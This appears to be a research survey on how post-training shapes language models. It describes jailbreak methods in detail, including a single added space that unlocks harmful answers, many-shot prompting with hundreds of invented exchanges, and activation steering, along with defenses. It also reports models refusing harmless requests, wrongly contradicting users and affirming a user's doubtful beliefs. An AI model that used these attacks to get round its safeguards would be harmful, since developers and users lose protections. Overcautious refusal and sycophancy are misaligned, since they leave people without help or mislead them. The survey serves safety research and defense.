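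Anthropic tested whether the probabilities Claude gives for a fair coin flip depend on which task the assistant would prefer. It paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, and assigned heads and tails both ways to control for a bias toward the word "heads", which made 50 variants. Claude systematically gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Anthropic's role labels are ordinary words, so the base model could process the same input without encountering markers it wasn't trained on.

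The effect is large when measured by KL divergence. If only "heads" and "tails" are counted, Claude's probabilities in the printed example are 0.989 and 0.011. The divergence from a base model that gives each outcome 0.5 is 0.63, close to the maximum possible against that base model, which is ln 2, or 0.69. This comparison covers one word, in text that post-training did not directly train.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that several families of open-weight models, like Claude, favor harmless tasks when predicting the user's words. The preference was small or near zero in base models, emerged in post-training and grew with model size. Narrow fine-tuning could shift it without training on any user turns, which is direct evidence that changes on the assistant's side spread to the user's. Nguyen concludes that post-training affects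 the model's representation of the user. But the same results would appear if the preference had spread to every kind of text, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a similar test on text with no user, such as a story.

Post-training may also shape the user's turn in less welcome ways. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) studies what models write when they must produce the user's next message after an answer. Real users often follow up on the answer, but a model post-trained mainly on single questions and answers may start a new question instead, because that is what the user's turn contained in its data. Further training on longer, collaborative conversations raised the rate of follow-ups, so the training data have some effect. But if developers masked the user's words, the model cannot have learned this pattern by predicting them, and the effect must be indirect. The developers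 of the models in the study have not released their post-training data, so the question remains open.

The assistant's caution can also appear outside dialogue. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document with instructions for producing a biological weapon. The model always changed the subject immediately and never added a step, but it did not apologize or decline as the assistant would. Anthropic gives no base-model figure for this test, but says that post-trained models generally show strong resistance to certain extremely harmful content.

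Post-training relies mostly on representations the base model already had. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal states into thousands of features, each active on a recognizable kind of text. A sparse autoencoder built for a base model usually works on the post-trained version too. Anthropic cites one study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the chat markers. Post-training could still have a large effect, because it can also change when the model uses its old features.

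### One added character

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that a stray space at the end of the chat format, just before the model's answer, often made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. An error in another experiment had introduced the space. They then gave a range of models 100 harmful requests with and without the space, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. This rule was right for 74 of the 80 answers they checked by hand.

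| Model | Harmful answers, normal format | Harmful answers, added space | Answers opening with a number, added space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 82% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | 98% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 97% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate also rose for larger models, from 22% to 79% for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. A space did not raise the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other single characters did, to as much as 33% and 58% respectively. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

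Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining data. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, normally join a space to the word after it, so a space is seldom a separate token. In 10,000 samples of web text, numbers made up at least 96% of the tokens that followed a lone space for five of the six tokenizers they examined, and 53% for Falcon's. A model given a lone space may therefore predict a number, which often starts a list, and go on to list steps instead of refusing. On this account, the model falls back on its pretraining prior, meaning what it would predict from pretraining alone, because post-training included no answers that began this way.

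The last column of the table only partly supports this explanation. None of the models opened an answer with a number under the normal format, but Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral did so most of the time after a space was added. ChatGLM never did, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 62%. The results better fit a broader explanation, in which the added space sharply changed which first tokens were likely in the affected models, whether or not those tokens were numbers. The likely first tokens stayed largely the same in Llama-2 and Llama-3.

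Llama-2 shares its tokenizer with Vicuna and Guanaco, so tokenization alone cannot explain why it resisted the added space. Under the normal format, Llama-2 opened every answer with a space, so the added space was the token it would have written anyway. To test whether training on answers that start with a space protects a model, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but put a space before each answer for only one copy. After an added space, that copy gave harmful answers 23% of the time, and the other copy 99%. Other punctuation still drew harmful answers from the copy trained with the spaces.

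These results don't establish reversion to base model behavior, because Lin and colleagues did not run the corresponding base models on the same inputs. Mistral-7B also solved school mathematics problems almost as well with the space as without it. It still did what users asked but refused much less often, which is a narrower failure than becoming a base model. Some of the other characters produced gibberish, which the scoring rule counted as harmful because it contained no refusal.

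### How far the role changes the predictions

If post-training affected only the assistant's turns, a model's predictions for the same text should be quite different when that text is in an assistant message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this in 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They placed the same neutral description, about 50 to 65 tokens long, in an assistant message, a user message and a system message (where developers put general instructions). They compared each model's next-token predictions at each position in the text, leaving out special tokens such as the chat markers.

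Let A, U and S be the predictions for the assistant, user and system versions. For each text, Li and colleagues took the median KL divergence over its positions, and then added up the results for 75 texts. Their measure is

ratio = min[ ΣKL(A ‖ U), ΣKL(A ‖ S) ] / ΣKL(U ‖ S).

A ratio of 1 means the assistant's version differs from the closer of the other two by as much as those two differ from each other.

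In 13 of the 25 models, internal states distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify their own messages when asked, and their median ratio was 5.1, compared with 1.3 for the other six. The median was 0.46 in the remaining 12 models, so switching between user and system changed their predictions more than switching to the assistant did.

For comparison, Li and colleagues changed one word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". In the seven models that recognized their own messages, this shifted predictions by a median of 8% as much as changing the role from user to assistant did. In the 12 models with no separate internal mark, the figure was 81%, so on neutral text the assistant label affected their predictions only slightly more than an ordinary word did.

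The difference between roles, where it exists, depends on a small part of the network's state. In six models, Li and colleagues replaced the assistant message's values along eight directions per layer with those from the user version. This left 6% to 26% of the original divergence, while replacing random directions left at least 92%. Small details of the format can also have a large effect. Qwen3.8-27B's format puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When they removed it and ran the model without reasoning, the probability that the model claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Other models, such as phi-4, kept an internal mark without this extra formatting.

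Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the mark, so architecture alone does not explain it. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops when reinforcement learning trains a model as an agent that must keep track of its own actions, but they have not compared checkpoints from before and after such training.

The experiment also did not compare the chat models with base models. A low ratio could mean that post-training changed predictions for all roles alike, or that it hardly changed predictions of a neutral description in any role. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model writes more like its base model in the user's turn. It does show that the role label matters much more in some chat models than in others, so generalizing from Claude is risky.

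### A predictor, a leaking persona or a hidden agent

Anthropic describes several views of what a post-trained model is. On the "operating system" view, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and the assistant is a character in the simulation. In the strict form of this view, the network is still a pure predictor of text after post-training, which has changed only how it models the assistant. This fits the notebook file and the continued program well, but not the coin flip, because a change in how the network models the assistant's character gives a pure predictor no reason to expect a user's coin to land on the side the assistant prefers.

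A defender of this view could reply that post-training has taught the network to expect stories in which things turn out as the assistant would like. The network would still be a predictor, but its expectations would differ from its base model's even where the assistant isn't speaking. Post-trained models also have worse perplexity and a few new features, which is evidence against the claim that post-training leaves the predictor otherwise unchanged.

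On a looser view, the assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. This easily explains the coin flip, the abandoned instructions and Nguyen's results, but it does not predict which traits will leak, or where. If they leaked evenly into all text, it would be hard to explain why the role label changes predictions so strongly in the seven models.

Others suspect an agent behind the persona. They think the network has its own goals and plays the assistant to serve them, an idea pictured online as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. The coin flip fits this view if the network's preferences mirror the assistant's. The cat poem counts against the stronger versions, because Claude produced file settings when it had no user to deceive and no role to play. Anthropic also reports that in typical cases it sees no more sign of coherent goals outside dialogues than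 in base models. This is weak evidence against an agent that acts only in rare circumstances or hides its aims.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For example, a model trained to hold users' attention might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, and so pursue a goal that none of its characters has. None of the experiments on text outside the assistant's turn tests for such a mechanism.

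Anthropic thinks its observations do little to decide among these views. They do make the strict predictor view hard to defend, and a leak whose strength depends on the context seems the simplest explanation for the rest. The coin flip can't distinguish such a leak from a hidden agent, because the assistant's preferences and the network's supposed goals coincide there, so researchers would need a case in which the two differ.

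### Odd behavior that post-training causes

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) argues that some strange output comes from post-training itself rather than from a return to base model behavior. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behavior. If the prompts in a set share some incidental feature, the model may learn to respond to that feature.

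Murray and colleagues built a search tool to find such failures. It combines descriptions of prompts, such as "contains technical content", and has one language model write prompts that fit them. Another model scores the answers for a chosen fault, and the tool favors the descriptions that led to high scores. The table gives the percentage of real violations among the 75 final results for each model and fault.

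| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring the user's other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
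| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

Because the tool looks for failures, these figures do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. The failures did not depend on a prompt's exact wording, though. When Murray and colleagues reworded the leading prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of the answers, with mathematics again the exception.

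Tülu 3 sometimes writes code in reply to formally worded questions that don't call for any. Its developers published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for causes. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those cases come from a single set of programming exercises. Another set pairs mathematics problems in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that use a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the module's results. The model had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but when Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, it still used the module 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

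Tülu 3's answers tend to contradict true claims about inventions, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues tested whether its training data cause this. The data include about 250 questions that name the wrong inventor, with answers that correct the mistake. The researchers trained models on varying numbers of these examples and of questions that name the right inventor. Removing the corrections reduced the errors, and so did adding questions that name the right inventor.

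In both the lone space and the lightning rod examples, a model reacts to a surface pattern in its training data, but the patterns come from different phases of training. Adding examples with a leading space reduced Vicuna's weakness, which came from a gap in post-training. Tülu 3's denials came from post-training examples, and removing those examples reduced the denials. Varying the post-training data, where they are available, can therefore help identify the cause.

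## Filling the context with examples

Tülu 3's tendency to deny true claims about inventions came partly from examples in its training data. A language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word too, even without instructions.

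Many-shot prompting can override the assistant persona by exploiting the model's ability to pick up patterns from examples in its context. The prompt contains dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves in a way that post-training discouraged, such as insulting the user, and ends with a real question. With enough examples, the model answers as the invented assistant would. Such a prompt can follow the chat format exactly and is degenerate only because it repeats one pattern throughout.

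### From five examples to hundreds

Long prompts of this kind became practical when developers extended context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested these prompts on harmful requests, on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and on harmless questions that the invented assistant answered with insults. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date, but the way the effect grew with the number of examples still matters.

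The examples did not have to be on the same topic as the final question. Examples from many harmful topics other than deception made Claude 2.0 comply with deceptive requests about as often as examples of deception did, but examples of discrimination alone did not. The model seems to have inferred something more general about the invented assistant from the varied examples than from the single-topic ones.

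The examples did not need the usual role labels either. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and the prompts still worked. As the examples accumulated, the network's internal states at the substitute labels came to resemble those at the real ones. A model can apparently learn from context which text to treat as the assistant's.

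### A power law for the unwanted response

To see changes too small to show up in sampled answers, Anil and colleagues measured the model's loss on the unwanted response, which is −ln of the probability the model gives it. The average loss after n examples followed a power law,

loss = C · n^(−a) + K,

where C sets the height of the curve, a sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor. On a graph with logarithmic axes and K = 0, this is a straight line with slope −a. In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed curves of the same form. That is some evidence that many-shot prompting relies on the general ability to learn from examples. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, so their curves were steeper.

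Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made a single harmful request less likely to succeed, but each further example helped the attack as much as it had before the training. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten bad examples, and tested them with up to 30. This training also made a single harmful request less likely to succeed, but hardly changed the effect of each further example.

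Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If K = 0, a = 0.5 and C quadruples, the model needs 16 times as many examples to reach the same loss, because 16^0.5 = 4. The table converts the loss to a probability, e^(−loss), for several curves.

| C | a | 1 example | 100 examples | 1,600 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 67% | 90% | 96% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001% | 20% | 67% | 85% |
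| 4 | 0.25 | 1.8% | 28% | 53% | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Raising C from 4 to 16 makes the response more than 100,000 times less likely after one example, which would look like a great success in an ordinary safety test, but 1,600 examples bring the probability back to 67%. If C stays at 4 and the slope is halved instead, the probability after one example doesn't change, but it takes 10,000 examples to reach 67%. With a flat curve, the probability never gets that high. Raising C may still be good enough in practice if the context window is short.

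The loss can fall without a change in the model's behavior. In a later study of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell steadily while the rate of harmful answers stayed near zero over most of the range. This is possible because a response can become a thousand times more likely and still be rare.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

In Anthropic's persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Examples in a prompt can serve as evidence in the same way. If each one is r times as likely under an unwanted persona as under the trained assistant, then after n examples

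odds of the persona = prior odds × rⁿ.

Suppose that post-training has reduced the persona's prior odds to one in a million and that r is 1.2, so each example is only weak evidence. Reaching even odds then takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.2), or about 76, examples. The persona's probability rises abruptly, from 0.9% after 50 examples to 51% after 76 and 99% after 100. Adding a fixed number of examples always offsets the same factor in the prior odds, so if more post-training makes the persona another million times less likely, to one in a trillion, even odds take about 152 examples.

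Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist might, among other personas. The probability of answering the next question in character followed an S-shaped curve, as Bayes' rule predicts. But the evidence added up more slowly than in the worked example. Their equation is

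ln(odds) = b + g · n^p,

where b is the log of the prior odds, g is the strength of the evidence, and p is less than 1, so each example counts for less than the one before. If p were 0.5 and 76 examples still sufficed at prior odds of one in a million, one in a trillion would take about 300 examples instead of 152. A lower prior therefore protects a model better than the simple calculation suggests, though the number of examples remains finite.

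Bigelow and colleagues also changed the prior without changing the prompt, using a technique called activation steering. They took a vector pointing from ordinary answers toward the persona's and added it to the model's internal states. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, this moved the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt held, shifting the whole curve left or right. With this effect included, the equation's predictions of the point at which the persona took over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values. That is impressive for an equation with only four fitted parameters, but the equation describes averages over many prompts and was less successful outside the range where steering behaves smoothly.

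In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-trained model had a lower prior for harmful answers and for three unwanted personas, but with enough examples, the estimated probability of the unwanted behavior rose to near certainty in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training lowered the prior but did not remove the knowledge of how to produce the behavior.

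Their experiments on small models show that post-training does not always merely lower a prior. They trained networks on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on one of the five. A little fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior toward that source. With more fine-tuning, the networks also became worse at predicting the other sources, and larger networks needed more of it before the other sources stopped reappearing in context. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed the networks' knowledge more than fine-tuning on examples did, even for the preferred source. The effect may therefore depend on how much post-training developers do and which method they use.

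It is also uncertain whether the models apply Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule with a constant r of 1.2, each further example should cut the loss by about a sixth once the persona has become likely. Under a power law with a = 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many examples, so the two accounts cannot both be exactly right. Arora and colleagues tested seven post-trained models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and found average errors of 16.3% for the Bayesian curve, 16.8% for a power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation. They say the Bayesian account is compatible with the models' behavior, but that they have not proved it.

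### A theorem about unlikely behavior

If examples are evidence, enough of them should bring out any character to which the model gives some probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 on some quality, such as politeness, and divide the model's distribution over texts into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

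P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊,

where w, the weight of the bad part, is greater than zero. The theorem needs two further assumptions. After every possible prompt, the bad part's next sentence must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number. And however much text the bad part has already written, the KL divergence of its next sentence from the good part's must on average exceed some fixed amount D. Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

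(1/D) · (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the worked example. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies that part's odds by about e^D, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If w is one in a billion, D = 6 and ε = 0.1, the required length is (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/6, or about four sentences. Choosing the best of m answers with a reward model adds only ln m to the sum in parentheses.

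The theorem applies only when some part of the model persistently produces the behavior in question, so it does not show that a prompt can elicit any behavior of nonzero probability, as people often summarize it. For example, it would not apply to a model that inserted an insult at random once in a million sentences, whatever the context, and no prompt could make that model's insults more likely. Any distribution can be divided into a better and a worse part, but the worse part may not be a persistent character that text can bring out. The theorem assumes that a post-trained model still contains such a character, which is an empirical question.

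The result from Wolf and colleagues also has practical limits. It guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, not that a long answer will be. They prove that a suitable prompt exists by drawing it from the bad part of the model, which nobody can extract from a real model. For their experiments, they instead used sentences from a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. The original chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, as their estimates implied, and a standard prompt asking for good behavior delayed this by about one sentence. These experiments make the theory plausible but don't test its central assumption, because the copy became disagreeable through extra training.

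In the experiments, the estimate of D for the chat model was five times that for the model before post-training, which complicates the idea that post-training only lowers a prior. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may make bad behavior less likely but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, so that each bad sentence carries more weight as evidence.

### Is it the pattern or the length?

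Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might weaken the effect of a model's training. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the examples from that of length. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes, filling contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and then asking 50 harmful questions. The models used for screening had refused these questions without the added material. GPT-4o judged the answers, with about 96% accuracy on a test sample.

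| Material in the context | Rate of harmful answers, compared with varied harmful examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions with harmless answers | Similar or higher, and higher at every length in the Llama models |
| One question and answer, repeated | Higher in the Llama models |
| Published essays | Much higher in the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen 2.5 model |
| Meaningless placeholder text | Similar or higher in the Llama models |

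Kim and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples at fixed total lengths and found that the rate depended mostly on length. In many models it peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas a power law would rise smoothly. Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found little difference between topics. They suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than the ones Anil and colleagues generated for the purpose.

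These results do not show that filler alone makes a model comply, because the prompts in the comparisons above began by telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied. When harmful examples followed a neutral instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The filler may therefore have weakened the model's resistance to a hostile instruction without giving it a reason to comply. The essays and the placeholder text are better controls than the harmless questions and answers, which all show an assistant doing what the user asks.

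A long run of identical text can also draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, as a repeated word does. Kim and colleagues did not examine attention, so the cause of the length effect is unknown.

In the personality experiments, however, the model must have learned from the content of the examples, because length cannot explain its answers. In the questions that Bigelow and colleagues used, the persona's answer was "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A model that had merely lost its caution, or had begun to agree with everything, would have matched the persona on about half the questions, but this model matched it on nearly all of them. Refusal is a cruder measure, because a model can stop refusing for many reasons. Length and content both seem to have an effect, and we can't tell from a rising rate of harmful answers which one is responsible.

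### Making the curve flatter

Some defenses change only the prompt. In tests by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0 complied with 61% of deceptive requests when the context contained 205 examples. Adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced this to 2%. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%, perhaps because the bad examples far outnumbered them. Anil and colleagues did not test how much the warnings interfere with ordinary use.

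Ackerman and Panickssery showed in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) that fine-tuning can also change the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary conversations mixed with ones in which the assistant returned to good behavior after many bad examples. They combined this with a filter that removes genuine role markers from the user's text, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The table gives the slope of the loss on the unwanted answer when the prompt used these substitutes. A negative slope means more examples made the answer more likely.

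| Unwanted behavior | Slope before fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful answers, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful answers, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 |

With genuine markers, the slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001. On the longest prompts tested, which had 28 or 48 examples, the original model was highly susceptible, while the fine-tuned model produced almost no unwanted answers. The fine-tuned model still learned harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. This suggests that a model can resist bad examples without losing its ability to learn from good ones.

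Anil and colleagues may have seen no change in slope because their training prompts contained at most ten bad examples, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery used between 8 and 65. The models and data also differed, so this is only a guess.

On the first set of harmful questions, the curve still falls after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the length of its context window, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model at 128,000 tokens. A prompt can therefore hold enough examples to reach the predicted failure point, and nobody has shown that the flatter curve continues that far.

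The filter alone stopped the unwanted answers on three of the four sets. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, found that unusual role labels seemed to make many-shot prompts more effective. The difference may come from the chat formats. Llama marks roles with special tokens, and once the filter has removed them, a user's ordinary text cannot reproduce them. Anthropic's format marks roles with plain words, which other plain words can imitate more closely.

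Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question. They report that this greatly reduced harmful answers from two open models and from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retraining. They based the method on the internal states of two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models. The state at the end of a harmful question started out among those of other harmful questions and moved gradually toward those of harmless ones as the number of bad examples rose from 1 to 16.

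Chen and colleagues explain this movement as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading N harmful examples has the same effect as training on them. Their derivation does not establish this, because it defines the new internal state as the one a training step on the examples would produce, and then calculates where that step leads. They also say that the refusal example pulls the question's state back, but in these models a token's state depends only on earlier text. An example after the question can affect only the states that follow it, including those from which the model writes its answer.

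The position of the example may still matter. Under the simple form of Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence makes no difference. But comparing the results of Anil and colleagues with those of Chen and colleagues suggests that one refusal at the end of a prompt works much better than several at the beginning. If so, the models give recent text extra weight. A proper test would put the same example at different positions in the same prompt.

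### Why the result is seldom reversion

Many-shot prompting relies on the ability to learn from examples, which models acquire in pretraining because much of the text they are trained to predict continues some pattern. Post-training keeps this ability and may improve it. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, the post-trained Llama model generally learned from examples better than its base model did, except on harmful requests.

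A base model given the same hundred insults would probably write another insult, so a small KL divergence between the two models would not show that the aligned model had reverted. The same is true of a long run of one word. None of these studies measures the divergence in aspects of the answer that the examples leave open, such as its style or length.

The examples need not resemble anything the base model would write by default. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sentences of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped, and with enough examples the model adopted the wrong labels. Neither the assistant nor the base model would tend to label news this way without the examples. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the chat model's predictions moved toward those of the disagreeable copy that had written the prompt. That copy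 was a post-trained model with further training, so the chat model was not moving toward its base model.

Harmless examples have the opposite effect from the one reversion would predict. Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base model and found that the base model became more likely to give harmful answers after harmful examples, but not after harmless ones. The post-trained model was less affected than the base model by harmful examples, but more affected by harmless ones. If harmless examples had returned it to base model behavior, its rate of harmful answers should have stayed low, as the base model's did. A plausible reason is that post-training had taught the model to be helpful, and hundreds of helpful answers strengthened that tendency at the expense of its caution.

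Many-shot prompting can still bring out behavior that post-training was supposed to suppress, and in that respect it supports the view that post-training is shallow. The comparison by Arora and colleagues is the best evidence for this. Ackerman and Panickssery obtained flatter curves, which is evidence that this weakness is not a fixed limit of post-training, at least at the lengths they tested.

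## Long conversations and drift from the assistant persona

Long conversations can change a model's behavior much as many-shot prompts do, even when nobody has deliberately filled them with examples. A chatbot that begins by questioning a user's theory may end by endorsing it, and a coding agent that usually denies having preferences may name a favorite programming language after hours of work. Researchers call this persona drift. The model may be returning to base model behavior, but it may also have shifted to another character or picked up the tone of the conversation.

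### A direction that separates the assistant from other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for drift in the internal states of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. For each character they combined five instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that were out of character and sorted the rest into those that fully played the character and those in which the model still identified itself as an AI. They then averaged the model's middle-layer state over each group. A character could therefore have two vectors, and the total came to between 377 and 463, depending on the model. The default assistant's vector came from the same questions with neutral instructions or none. The axis is the difference

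v = (vector of the default assistant) − (average vector of the characters the model fully played).

The projection of a state h onto this direction, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how much the model's current state resembles the assistant's.

In a second analysis, Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction without using the assistant's vector, by computing the line along which the characters differ most from one another. In all three models, this line ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. A position on this line gives little information about which character has replaced the assistant. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, not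 as the one true direction of the assistant.

The researchers tested whether the direction affects behavior by steering the models' activations toward or away from the assistant. A model told to be an economist normally still describes itself as an AI. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. With stronger steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the question, but they still replied in character instead of continuing the prompt.

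Much of this structure exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the post-trained version, each of its character vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the post-trained model's matching vector. This shows how the base model represents the characters, but not how often it would write as them. Lu and colleagues therefore also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axes from their post-trained versions. When the base models completed openings such as "My job is to", steering toward the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose.

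A base model can presumably write text at either end of the axis, such as a consultant's report at the assistant end or a ghost story at the other. A low projection therefore shows only that the current voice is unlike the assistant's, not that the model has reverted to base model behavior.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models drifted only slightly when they helped with coding or writing, but much further when a user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them on whether AI is conscious. In one such conversation, Qwen hedged carefully at first but ended by telling a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

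The subject of the latest message seems to matter more than the number of messages before it. A statistical model given only the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the change from the previous answer. Earlier turns still have an indirect influence because they shape what the user says next. Drift can also reverse. After Qwen played a dealer in inside information, several ordinary how-to questions brought its state back to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, although it had consistently complied before.

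A model's distance from the assistant persona moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with harmful requests. The correlation between the first answer's distance from the assistant persona and the rate of harmful second answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was close to the assistant persona.

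### Limiting the drift inside the network

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection and changes the state only when the projection falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v has been scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical value and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

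Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on 1,100 prompts with instructions to play a harmful character. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the study gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, so even with the larger reduction, at least a quarter of answers were still harmful. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the capping settings from many candidates by their results on these same tests, so a fresh test might show a smaller benefit or larger drops in capability. None of the three models had reasoning switched on, and none was a frontier model.

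### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Coding kept models close to the assistant persona in those short conversations. Using a different measure, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift in much longer coding sessions in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 real sessions from people who work with coding agents, and tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps. At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", then discarded the copy so the question could not affect later measurements.

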